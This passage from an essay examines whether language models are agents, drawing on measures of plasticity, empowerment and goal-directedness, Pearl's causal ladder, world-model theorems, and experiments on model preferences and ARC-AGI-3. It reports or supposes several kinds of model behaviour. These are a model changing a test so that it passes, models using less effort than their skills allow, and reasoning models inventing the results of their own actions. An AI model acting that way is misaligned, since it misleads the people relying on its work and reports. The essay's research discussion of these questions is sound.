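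Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The conclusions below about a thermostat, a rock and Codex come from applying the definitions to simplified cases, not from Abel and colleagues.

Suppose a thermostat reads only "cold" or "warm" and can only turn a heater on or off. The next reading is warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. Its last action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next reading, and that reading determines its next action, so its plasticity is 0.47 bits per step. If it breaks and leaves the heater on permanently, its plasticity drops to zero.

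The thermostat's empowerment depends on the set of agents. If the set contains only this thermostat, its empowerment is zero, because its action can be predicted from the past readings and so carries no new information. A thermostat that occasionally misfired would score above zero. On this reading an unreliable thermostat is an agent and a reliable one is not, which is hard to accept. Alternatively, the set could include any controller that can be wired to the heater. The maximum is then 0.53 bits per step, which is the information that a controller that tossed a coin would share with the readings. But that number describes the position of the switch in the room, and would be the same for any device in that position.

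A rock on a windy hillside also has some plasticity if one counts the random gusts as its observations and its rolling left or right as its actions. The rock's empowerment is zero if the set of agents contains only rocks that go where the wind pushes them. It may be positive if the set includes things that could steer, since steering behind a boulder would change which gusts arrive. One can defend treating the rock and the thermostat differently, because people connect new controllers to heaters but not to rocks. However, that defence relies on a fact that is not in the formulas, as one would expect if agency depends on a frame.

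Within one conversation, Codex passes easily. Its observations are requests and test results, and its actions are messages and tool calls. A result of 55 instead of 50 changes which file it opens, and its edit changes what the next test prints. But Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where nothing could have turned out differently, so we have to count the programmer's choice of task as part of the environment and treat it as uncertain. And if Codex always chooses the most probable token, then, like the reliable thermostat, it has zero empowerment unless the set of agents includes alternatives.

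A model's plasticity across conversations depends on what is kept between them. Suppose Codex repairs the delivery rule on Monday and works for an unrelated customer on Tuesday, with the same weights and no saved notes. Monday's observations then have no influence on Tuesday's actions, so the plasticity from one day to the next is zero. If Codex instead returns to the same shop, Monday's observations may affect Tuesday's actions through the corrected file. In both cases its empowerment lasts, because the repaired program goes on charging the right amount, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

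Abel and colleagues also describe a variant that measures how far observations influence an agent's internal state instead of its actions. If one takes that state to be the weights, the plasticity of Codex in use is zero even during a conversation. This variant comes closest to what Buckman means by slowness. (Engineers also speak of a "loss of plasticity" when a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning, which is a separate matter.)

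### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A rule can score well on both quantities without pursuing any goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a measure that does involve goals. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, rates a system by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

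Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To score it, one first proposes a goal, obtaining the cheese. One then works out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of success, making its behaviour as random as that level allows, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. Finally, one takes whichever of these predictions fits best and subtracts the score of a blind guess:

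MEG = average log(predicted probability of the actual choice) − log(1 / number of options).

The best prediction here assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going to the cheese and scores −0.50 on average. A blind guess assigns 0.5 to each side and scores −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MEG is zero for a mouse that moves at random and for any system that cannot affect whether its supposed goal is achieved. The maximum grows with the number of decisions because a longer series gives more evidence that the behaviour is not accidental.

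MEG gives the same score for seeking a thing as for avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and explain how to give such behaviour a negative score. A high score also does not require sophisticated behaviour. If switching the heater correctly is the only best response to each reading, a working thermostat gets the maximum score for every decision it makes.

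In the repair, MEG can separate two easily confused goals, making the test pass and making the program follow the shop's rule. Suppose that Codex corrects the shop's code in every run and never touches the test. MEG is zero for the first goal, which does not predict this choice because changing the test would have worked equally well. MEG is 0.69 for the second. If Codex had no way to make the test pass without following the rule, both goals would receive the same score.

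*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) bases its main objection on this kind of ambiguity. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. We can always make a goal more specific, and no finite set of experiments will distinguish every version. The objection is correct, but it also applies to people, and we still learn a good deal about what they want. A programmer doesn't need to know the exact content of Codex's goal if she only needs to know whether it will tamper with her tests.

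Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are less troubling. If there is no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MEG is then zero, but they object that zero is also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. It seems more natural to say that a corridor without cheese provides no evidence, and to test the mouse in one with cheese. They also point out that a low score may reflect inability instead of indifference. A later measure from Everitt and colleagues addresses this by comparing what a system does with what its abilities would allow.

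Adding a second mouse causes a more serious problem. If two mice compete for the cheese and move at the same time, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and each may have to reason about the other's reasoning. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and methods for handling such loops need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. MEG works on small problems with one agent, but AI agents increasingly work alongside people and other agents.

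Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can identify a system's goals by looking inside it, because different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and because part of a goal can lie outside the system, as when a mouse that only looks for something yellow reliably ends up with cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because it is doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all, and because researchers who look for goals usually examine a network's activity while it works, not its raw weights.

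Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a measurement of it describes how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations. But a claim about fit can be right or wrong. Once two people agree on the goal and the situation, the mouse's score of 0.19 does not depend on who calculates it.

### Pearl on simulated evolution

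Pearl's charge of blindness concerns what a system can learn from data. In his 2021 article on radical empiricism, he attacks the view that all knowledge comes from observed data, whether through the senses, culture or genes. Taken to its extreme, this view suggests that AI researchers could start with a network as simple as an amoeba, let it interact with its surroundings, mutate and reproduce, and eventually get an intelligence like Einstein's.

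Pearl's first objection is about speed. He cites a 1950 paper by Alan Turing to argue that evolution is too slow, and adds that most mutations are useless or harmful. Existing knowledge speeds up learning because someone with a theory can tell which experiments are worth running. Pearl also wants machines to store knowledge in a form that can answer many questions without repeating the work of discovery, and to give their answers in terms of cause and effect, which is how people organise what they know. He accepts that radical empiricism may describe evolution correctly, but for machine learning he recommends both fitting data and interpreting it with models that people have made.

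Pearl and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also discussed by email whether causal reasoning is a special case of machine learning or machine learning is a supplement to causal reasoning. Pearl argued that machine learning is the supplement. He compared searching for causal structure without knowing what it looks like to searching a haystack for a needle without ever having seen a needle.

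The argument from speed applies better to random mutation than to gradient descent, which does not depend on lucky changes. The training text also contains many theories from people who knew which experiments to run, so a language model can learn from material the amoeba lacked. Pearl's stronger argument is that some questions cannot be answered from some kinds of data, no matter how much of it there is or how quickly a machine can process it.

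### The ladder of causation

Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs:

- association, or seeing: how likely is Y among cases where X happens to be 1? This is P(Y | X = 1).
- intervention, or doing: how likely is Y if someone sets X to 1? This is P(Y | do(X = 1)).
- counterfactuals, or imagining: given that X was 1 and Y happened, would Y have happened if X had been 0?

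In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl put all the achievements of deep learning on the lowest rung of his ladder of causation and called them "curve fitting". He presented this as a mathematical fact about what associations can establish.

Let X be whether a person takes a certain vitamin and Y whether they are healthy a year later. In model 1, the vitamin works. X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. In model 2, the vitamin does nothing. A hidden fair coin U decides whether a person has careful habits. Careful people always take the vitamin and careless people never do, so X equals U, and Y copies U with probability 0.9. Both models produce the same proportions:

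| | Healthy (Y = 1) | Not healthy (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vitamin (X = 1) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Does not take it (X = 0) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Under either model, someone who only observes will find that 90 per cent of those who take the vitamin are healthy. The models differ on what happens if a government gives the vitamin to everyone. In model 1, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9. In model 2, handing out vitamins does not change people's habits. Half of them are careful and have a 0.9 probability of being healthy, and half are careless and have a 0.1 probability, so the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. More observational data would not show which model is right, because both give the same probabilities for such data.

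An experiment would distinguish these models but leave some counterfactual questions open. Model 1 could work in two ways. In the first, a single random event with probability 0.1 reverses the vitamin's normal effect on a person. A woman who took the vitamin and is healthy did not have that event, so she would certainly have been unhealthy without the vitamin. In the second, separate random events decide her health with the vitamin and her health without it. Her good health now then tells us nothing about how she would have been without the vitamin, and the probability that she would have been unhealthy is 0.9. Every randomised trial gives the same results for both versions, 90 per cent healthy with the vitamin and 10 per cent without, but a court deciding whether the vitamin saved her would need to know which version is true.

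The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalises these examples. It assumes that the data come from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and some random noise. For almost every such model, the complete set of associations leaves some question about interventions unanswered, and the complete set of facts about interventions leaves some counterfactual question unanswered. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard. The theorem doesn't make every causal question unanswerable, and further assumptions can settle questions that the data leave open. For example, if we knew that nothing affected both vitamin use and health, the table alone would be enough to rule out model 2.

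*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) applies the result to current AI. Fokoué argues that any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and he includes virtually all current language models. He holds that if such a model seems to reason about causes, it must be drawing on regularities in its training data. One of his examples is a chest X-ray classifier that reaches 99 per cent accuracy by relying on hospital watermarks that happen to correlate with certain diagnoses, and then fails at another hospital.

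The X-ray example is sound, but it is weak evidence for a conclusion about language models. Fokoué also offers a theorem that a predictor can do well across all changes of environment only if it relies on causal features, because any other feature will mislead it in some environment. This is almost true by definition, since he defines the misleading features as those whose connection with the answer changes. The theorem also implies that a system that kept working across a wide range of new environments would have to be encoding causal structure. We need experiments to find out whether language models do so, because the way they were trained can't settle the question.

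### Learning about causes from text and from action

Pearl withdrew part of his argument in 2023. Dana Mackenzie, who wrote *The Book of Why* with him, asked for his reaction to ChatGPT in an interview, Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. Pearl answered that he had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and he had overlooked that text in the training data can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

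The vitamin example shows how this avoids the theorem's limit. A learner trained only on the table cannot distinguish model 1 from model 2. But suppose the training text includes the sentence "In a randomised trial, half of each group was healthy a year later." Although the learner receives that sentence passively, it reports the result of an intervention, and that result favours model 2. The theorem still holds for data on X and Y alone, but it doesn't apply to a learner that also has access to other people's conclusions about them.

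Pearl had tested ChatGPT with a puzzle from the book. A captain signals, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? ChatGPT first responded with remarks about the dangers of shooting people, but after several prompts it explained that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill him. Pearl gave the answer an A+, but he denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, because a question about inoculations with the same structure would require the same prompting from the beginning. His reason is a prediction about how a system from 2023 generalises, and later systems may do better or worse.

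Pearl's current position is more severe than his concession suggests. According to the summary of his January 2026 interview with Sam Harris, Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he holds that current language models are not progress towards AGI, and that more data and computing power will not overcome the limits set by the ladder. This position is compatible with the concession if repeating a causal conclusion differs from deriving one. A model that reads medical journals learns what doctors concluded from hospital records. If nobody has analysed the records of a new drug, the model may have no conclusion to repeat, and if the doctors were wrong, it may repeat their mistake.

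A system that acts depends less on other people's conclusions. In reinforcement learning, the data record how the environment responded to the model's own attempts. A program that could give vitamins to a hundred people at random, and saw that about 50 of them were healthy rather than 90, would soon rule out model 1. Codex does something similar within a single conversation when it changes only the comparison in the delivery rule and runs the test again.

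When Mackenzie asked whether reinforcement learning gets a machine to the second rung, Pearl agreed but put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can tell that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he said that without a causal model, it could not infer anything about a move it had never tried, or work out the effect of doing A and B together from having done each alone. Chess programs do evaluate moves they have never played, many by applying the rules of chess to look ahead. This supports Pearl's view that new actions call for a model, but a system might also acquire such a model just by learning to act well.

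### What a general agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a general agent must have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, simulators and several other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(next state | current state, action). These probabilities describe the effects of interventions, because the agent sets the action.

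The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes do not change over time. The agent sees the complete state and always responds the same way to the same history and goal. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach this state, then that one", or alternatives, such as "do this or that". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its permitted failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing else about the agent's design or training.

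The proof works by giving the agent alternatives and observing which one it pursues. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. A similar test for the vitamin example would have an agent treat 20 people and choose between two goals, having at least 15 of them healthy or having fewer than 15 healthy, with a different first move for each. A competent agent picks the first goal in model 1, where about 18 will be healthy, and the second in model 2, where about 10 will be. When the test is repeated with other thresholds, the point at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the probability itself.

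The error of the estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.9 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 21 and at most 0.01 for goals of depth 2,001. An agent that manages the shallower goals must already have learned enough to distinguish model 1 from model 2. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Richens and colleagues extracted models from trained agents in an experiment, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

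Their second theorem shows that this does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent need not have learned any transition probabilities, even if it chooses perfectly. It has to know which action is best, but not whether that action works nine times in ten or only six. Agents with longer-term goals may also remain ignorant of rare events. When an event's probability is tiny, the bound allows an error many times larger than the probability itself, so an agent could perform well for years without having learned about an accident that happens once in a million operations.

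Real software projects and hospitals do not meet the original assumptions, because no agent sees their complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to build a world model.

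In these theorems, saying that an agent "contains" a model means only that someone could work out the transition probabilities by querying the agent. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorems without using a model to choose actions. To establish that a network represents its environment and uses that representation, researchers have to find the representation inside the network and alter it.

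Still, given the result, a critic can't grant that a system is competent at a wide range of long goals and also hold that it has learned nothing about the effects of its actions. She can reasonably dispute that any given language model is competent in this sense, since the premise covers novel combinations of goals and not just familiar tasks. The theorem also doesn't show that the system has reached the third rung, counterfactuals. Transition probabilities describe what happens when an agent acts, and they are the same in both versions of the working vitamin. An agent could know them perfectly and still be unable to say whether the woman who took the vitamin would have been ill without it.

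## Experiments on whether models pursue goals

A model that builds a poor tower out of toy blocks may lack the skill to build a better one, or may have the skill and not use it. MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour, so it can give the model the same low score in either case. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by testing each model's skills one at a time and then checking how far the model uses them in a larger task. The paper defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

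### Skills that models leave unused

Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return).

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks out of a larger set. Two blocks picked at random give 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and full use of its skills would give 18 cm. The score is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5, so the model achieved half of the improvement over chance it was capable of. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's skills. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if its towers are as good as its measurements allow.

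Nobody can observe the full-capability return directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it. Their blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. If two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm tall, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time, while averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about one time in nine. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is their estimate of the full-capability return.

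Another task gave the model the heights of the blocks and required it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, to test how hard it works at a problem. In a longer version, the model also had to build the towers while the program replaced some of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

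Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the remaining gap might be noise. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job, and the longer conversation did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers from those single readings. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task.

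But a low score has more than one possible explanation. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops after one reading could be pursuing that goal instead of the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. People make similar compromises when they save effort on a job that matters little to them. A score of 0.5 therefore does not count against thin agency, though it suggests that these models are not relentless optimisers.

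Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its skills allowed.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025. They could not test reasoning models systematically, because these often invented the results of their own actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven newer models, asking them for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They ended some prompts by stressing how important it was to do well. A panel of language models compared the texts without being told which prompt had produced each one, and preferred those written after the added encouragement in 77 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The improvement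 was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Urging a model on teaches it nothing about writing essays, so these models had also been working below their ability. Part of the gain may reflect the judges' taste, because the models wrote longer essays, abstracts and reports with rarer words when urged on, and the judges tended to favour length and rare words.

### A model crossing a grid

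Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small OpenAI model, a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the model's own position. The model had to reach the goal one step at a time. It was shown the whole grid at every step, so poor memory or exploration could not explain its mistakes.

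The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floor to mazes without loops. The model attempted ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ten times each. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest routes. Every move was optimal on open floor, but only about two-thirds were in the densest mazes.

The researchers mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance, which should have suffered if the model had merely learned to favour certain layouts or directions. Its success therefore depended on where the goal was in relation to the walls.

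They then blocked the route with a locked door, so that the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in 100 per cent of runs. The key has no value in itself here, so fetching it makes sense only as a means to the goal, much as Codex had reason to find the delivery rule only because it needed the rule to repair the shop's program.

The result is less clear when the key has no use. With the door removed, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key, though it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction in the prompt did not fully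 override the association. Human players have similar habits, but a critic can fairly say that some of the moves were guided by habit as well as by the goal.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in a network's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity just before the model began writing its reasoning and just after it finished.

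Before the reasoning, a probe could identify what was in each cell with about 75 per cent accuracy. It located the model and the goal only roughly, but was less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids. It recovered the walls less well. On the medium-sized grids, a simpler probe limited to weighted sums of the activity reached only 39 per cent, compared with 76 for the better one, so the information was present but not easy to read. After the reasoning, the better probe's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, and the positions of the model and the goal became harder to recover.

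Information about planned moves changed differently. Another probe tried to read off the next ten moves all at once:

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The model's activity after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, while its earlier activity gave better predictions for longer ones. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the network from a broad picture of the grid towards the immediate choice. The five-move figure is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing, but routes often continue in one direction, and a guesser who knew this would also do better than chance. The figure is therefore better evidence of a rough sense of direction than of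 a detailed plan.

The maps the probes recovered also help explain some of the model's mistakes. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, as if the model had acted sensibly on a false belief. Some of this overlap must be coincidence, because a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some bad moves look good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the single most probable recovered map did. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for any given move to count as correct.

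A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used what the probes found, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was elsewhere on the grid. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the grid symbols or just before the answer. Replacing activity in a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. The study therefore shows that the model represents its goal and acts as if it were pursuing it, but not whether the representations the probes found cause its moves.

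### Do models bring preferences of their own?

The prompt supplied the goal in all of these experiments. Other experiments test whether models have stable preferences that did not come from a prompt. Such preferences would help to meet Goldstein and Levinstein's requirement of stable dispositions to act.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that they do. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. They then looked for a single scale of value, or utility, that could account for all the answers. On this scale, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, and the probability of choosing x over y is

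P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Such a scale fits badly if the preferences are circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triplets were circular, and the scale fitted better as models became more capable. Some of the values were unpleasant. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

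In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) doubted that a model's preferences stay the same whatever it is doing. They gave five models the same choices in a neutral setting and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one set of choices, the models picked which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Preferences differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons across models, questions and pairs of settings. Changing the task affected preferences much more than rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the output.

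With outcomes like those used by Mazeika and colleagues, the broad ranking stayed the same between settings but the exchange rates changed. The typical rate changed by a factor of 2.47, enough to turn ten lives for one into four for one or 25 for one. Treating the figure for GPT-4o as a fixed fact about its values would therefore be a mistake.

A model with stable preferences might still write a video script to suit the person who will speak it. This is a plausible explanation for the script, which has to be in the first person, but less so for a news article. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to the setting in the country questions. This needn't contradict the finding that preferences become more coherent with capability, because a model can be consistent within each setting and still change between them. But that kind of consistency is little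 help in predicting what the model will do in a new setting.

Besides exhorting their models, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models' preferences could motivate them. They first confirmed that each model's choices fitted a single scale of utility, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its text won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version and low in the other. Texts written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, no better than chance, and the outcome's rank made no reliable difference for any combination of model and task.

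The exhortations showed that the models could have written better. What the sponsor would fund also affected their writing, which got worse when the money was to go to a harmful cause. Yet the models did not appear to try harder for outcomes they ranked highly. This shows that a ranking can be coherent without working as a goal. It doesn't prove that the preferences are unreal, because a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for any client.

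*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing action by having 20 models choose a task and then start on it. In one experiment, models could do a short or a long version of the same job, and they chose the short version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative jobs of similar length, such as writing metaphors. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they preferred explaining concepts over giving relationship advice.

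The models' favourite questions asked for abstract reflection, which is also what they mostly wrote when the researchers let them write about anything. Of these 400 essays, 84 per cent were contemplative, with memory and attention the most common themes. Wang and colleagues call the preference for such questions "leisure"-seeking. They argue that many of the models' preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training do not easily explain them, since developers have good reason to want models that do tedious work.

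That argument is weaker than the evidence for the choices themselves. A model can make many mistakes when sorting 160 words, while a request for a metaphor has no wrong answer. If training rewarded correct answers, it could have made models favour short jobs when errors are possible, without making them dislike tedium. The models also generally preferred well-written questions, and the "leisure" questions were synthetic, whereas most of the questions they were compared with came from Quora. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, so they could not determine when the preferences arose.

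They also found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable. This trend was somewhat robust for the questions. For job tasks, it was no longer significant once they excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. A concurrent study by Yamin and co-authors, which Wang and colleagues cite, also looked at choices rather than stated preferences and found only moderate coherence. Some dispositions recur across models and tasks, but there is only weak evidence that one fixed scale of values underlies everything a model does.

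### Games that do not state their goal

Gardner and Baulin relayed the complaint that language models are not goal-directed apart from their prompts. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests a relevant ability, because the player has to discover the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out the rules from what changes, infer which state to aim for, and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A model receives each scene as text, along with the number of the level it has reached, and never sees its score.

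The score compares the number of actions a player uses with the number people needed, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean the player completed 60 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished a level. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones.

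The April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that leading models scored at most 0.50 per cent when the benchmark was released in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's methods of managing context.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, as Codex does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why this matters. The official harness discarded the private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game afresh each time. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness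 also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Astra's scores also depended far more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning, which developers can set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
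| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. It also corrects a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, noting that Sol had used the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the related criticism that the top score relied on software that rival developers cannot use.

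Other harnesses can apparently produce similar gains with another company's model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's report on its own product, but it fits the view that much of the gain comes from good memory management.

Scores still depend on the model. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent, Opus 5 about 30 and Astra almost 63, and differences in memory management don't explain that rise. With its reasoning preserved, Sol reached 38.3 per cent on the public games, whereas Astra came close to 100 on the semi-private ones. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but the gap is large.

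If a harness contained the rules of each game or named the goal, the model would not have to discover them. OpenAI's harness instead preserves conclusions that the model has reached itself. A person who forgot her plans after every move would also play badly, and if she solved the puzzle with the help of a diary, we would still credit her with solving it. This supports List's suggestion that the agent is the whole system. A model without its past reasoning is a poor candidate for pursuing any goal that takes more than a few steps.

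With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than even those systems that could finish the games. When the researchers also gave Astra a place to run its own code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. They attribute these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such help. They also stress that the games are small and predictable, with goals that someone set in advance, and do not claim that Astra is an AGI.

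### Finding a goal and having one

If language models only reproduce patterns from text, as Hattiangadi claims, their behaviour should break down when a goal requires unfamiliar steps. The game results are hard for her to explain. Neither the prompt nor, presumably, the training text stated the goal of a given game, yet Astra finished in fewer moves than most people. She could reply that it had learned more abstract patterns, such as how puzzle games tend to work. But if those patterns let a system identify a goal, choose steps because they lead there and correct its mistakes, the system does most of what thin agency requires. That still leaves Davidson's question about causes, which the grid study did not settle.

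These tests reward a model for adopting someone else's goal, however, so a higher score cannot bring a system closer to thick agency. ARC Prize uses the term "goal-setting" for the skill of identifying which state of a game to aim for, but the designers have already chosen that state. Similarly, a new employee who works out what her manager wants without being told shows initiative, but the aim is still the manager's. A system that had its own reasons not to stack blocks might score zero, and on this measure it would look the same as one that picked blocks at random.

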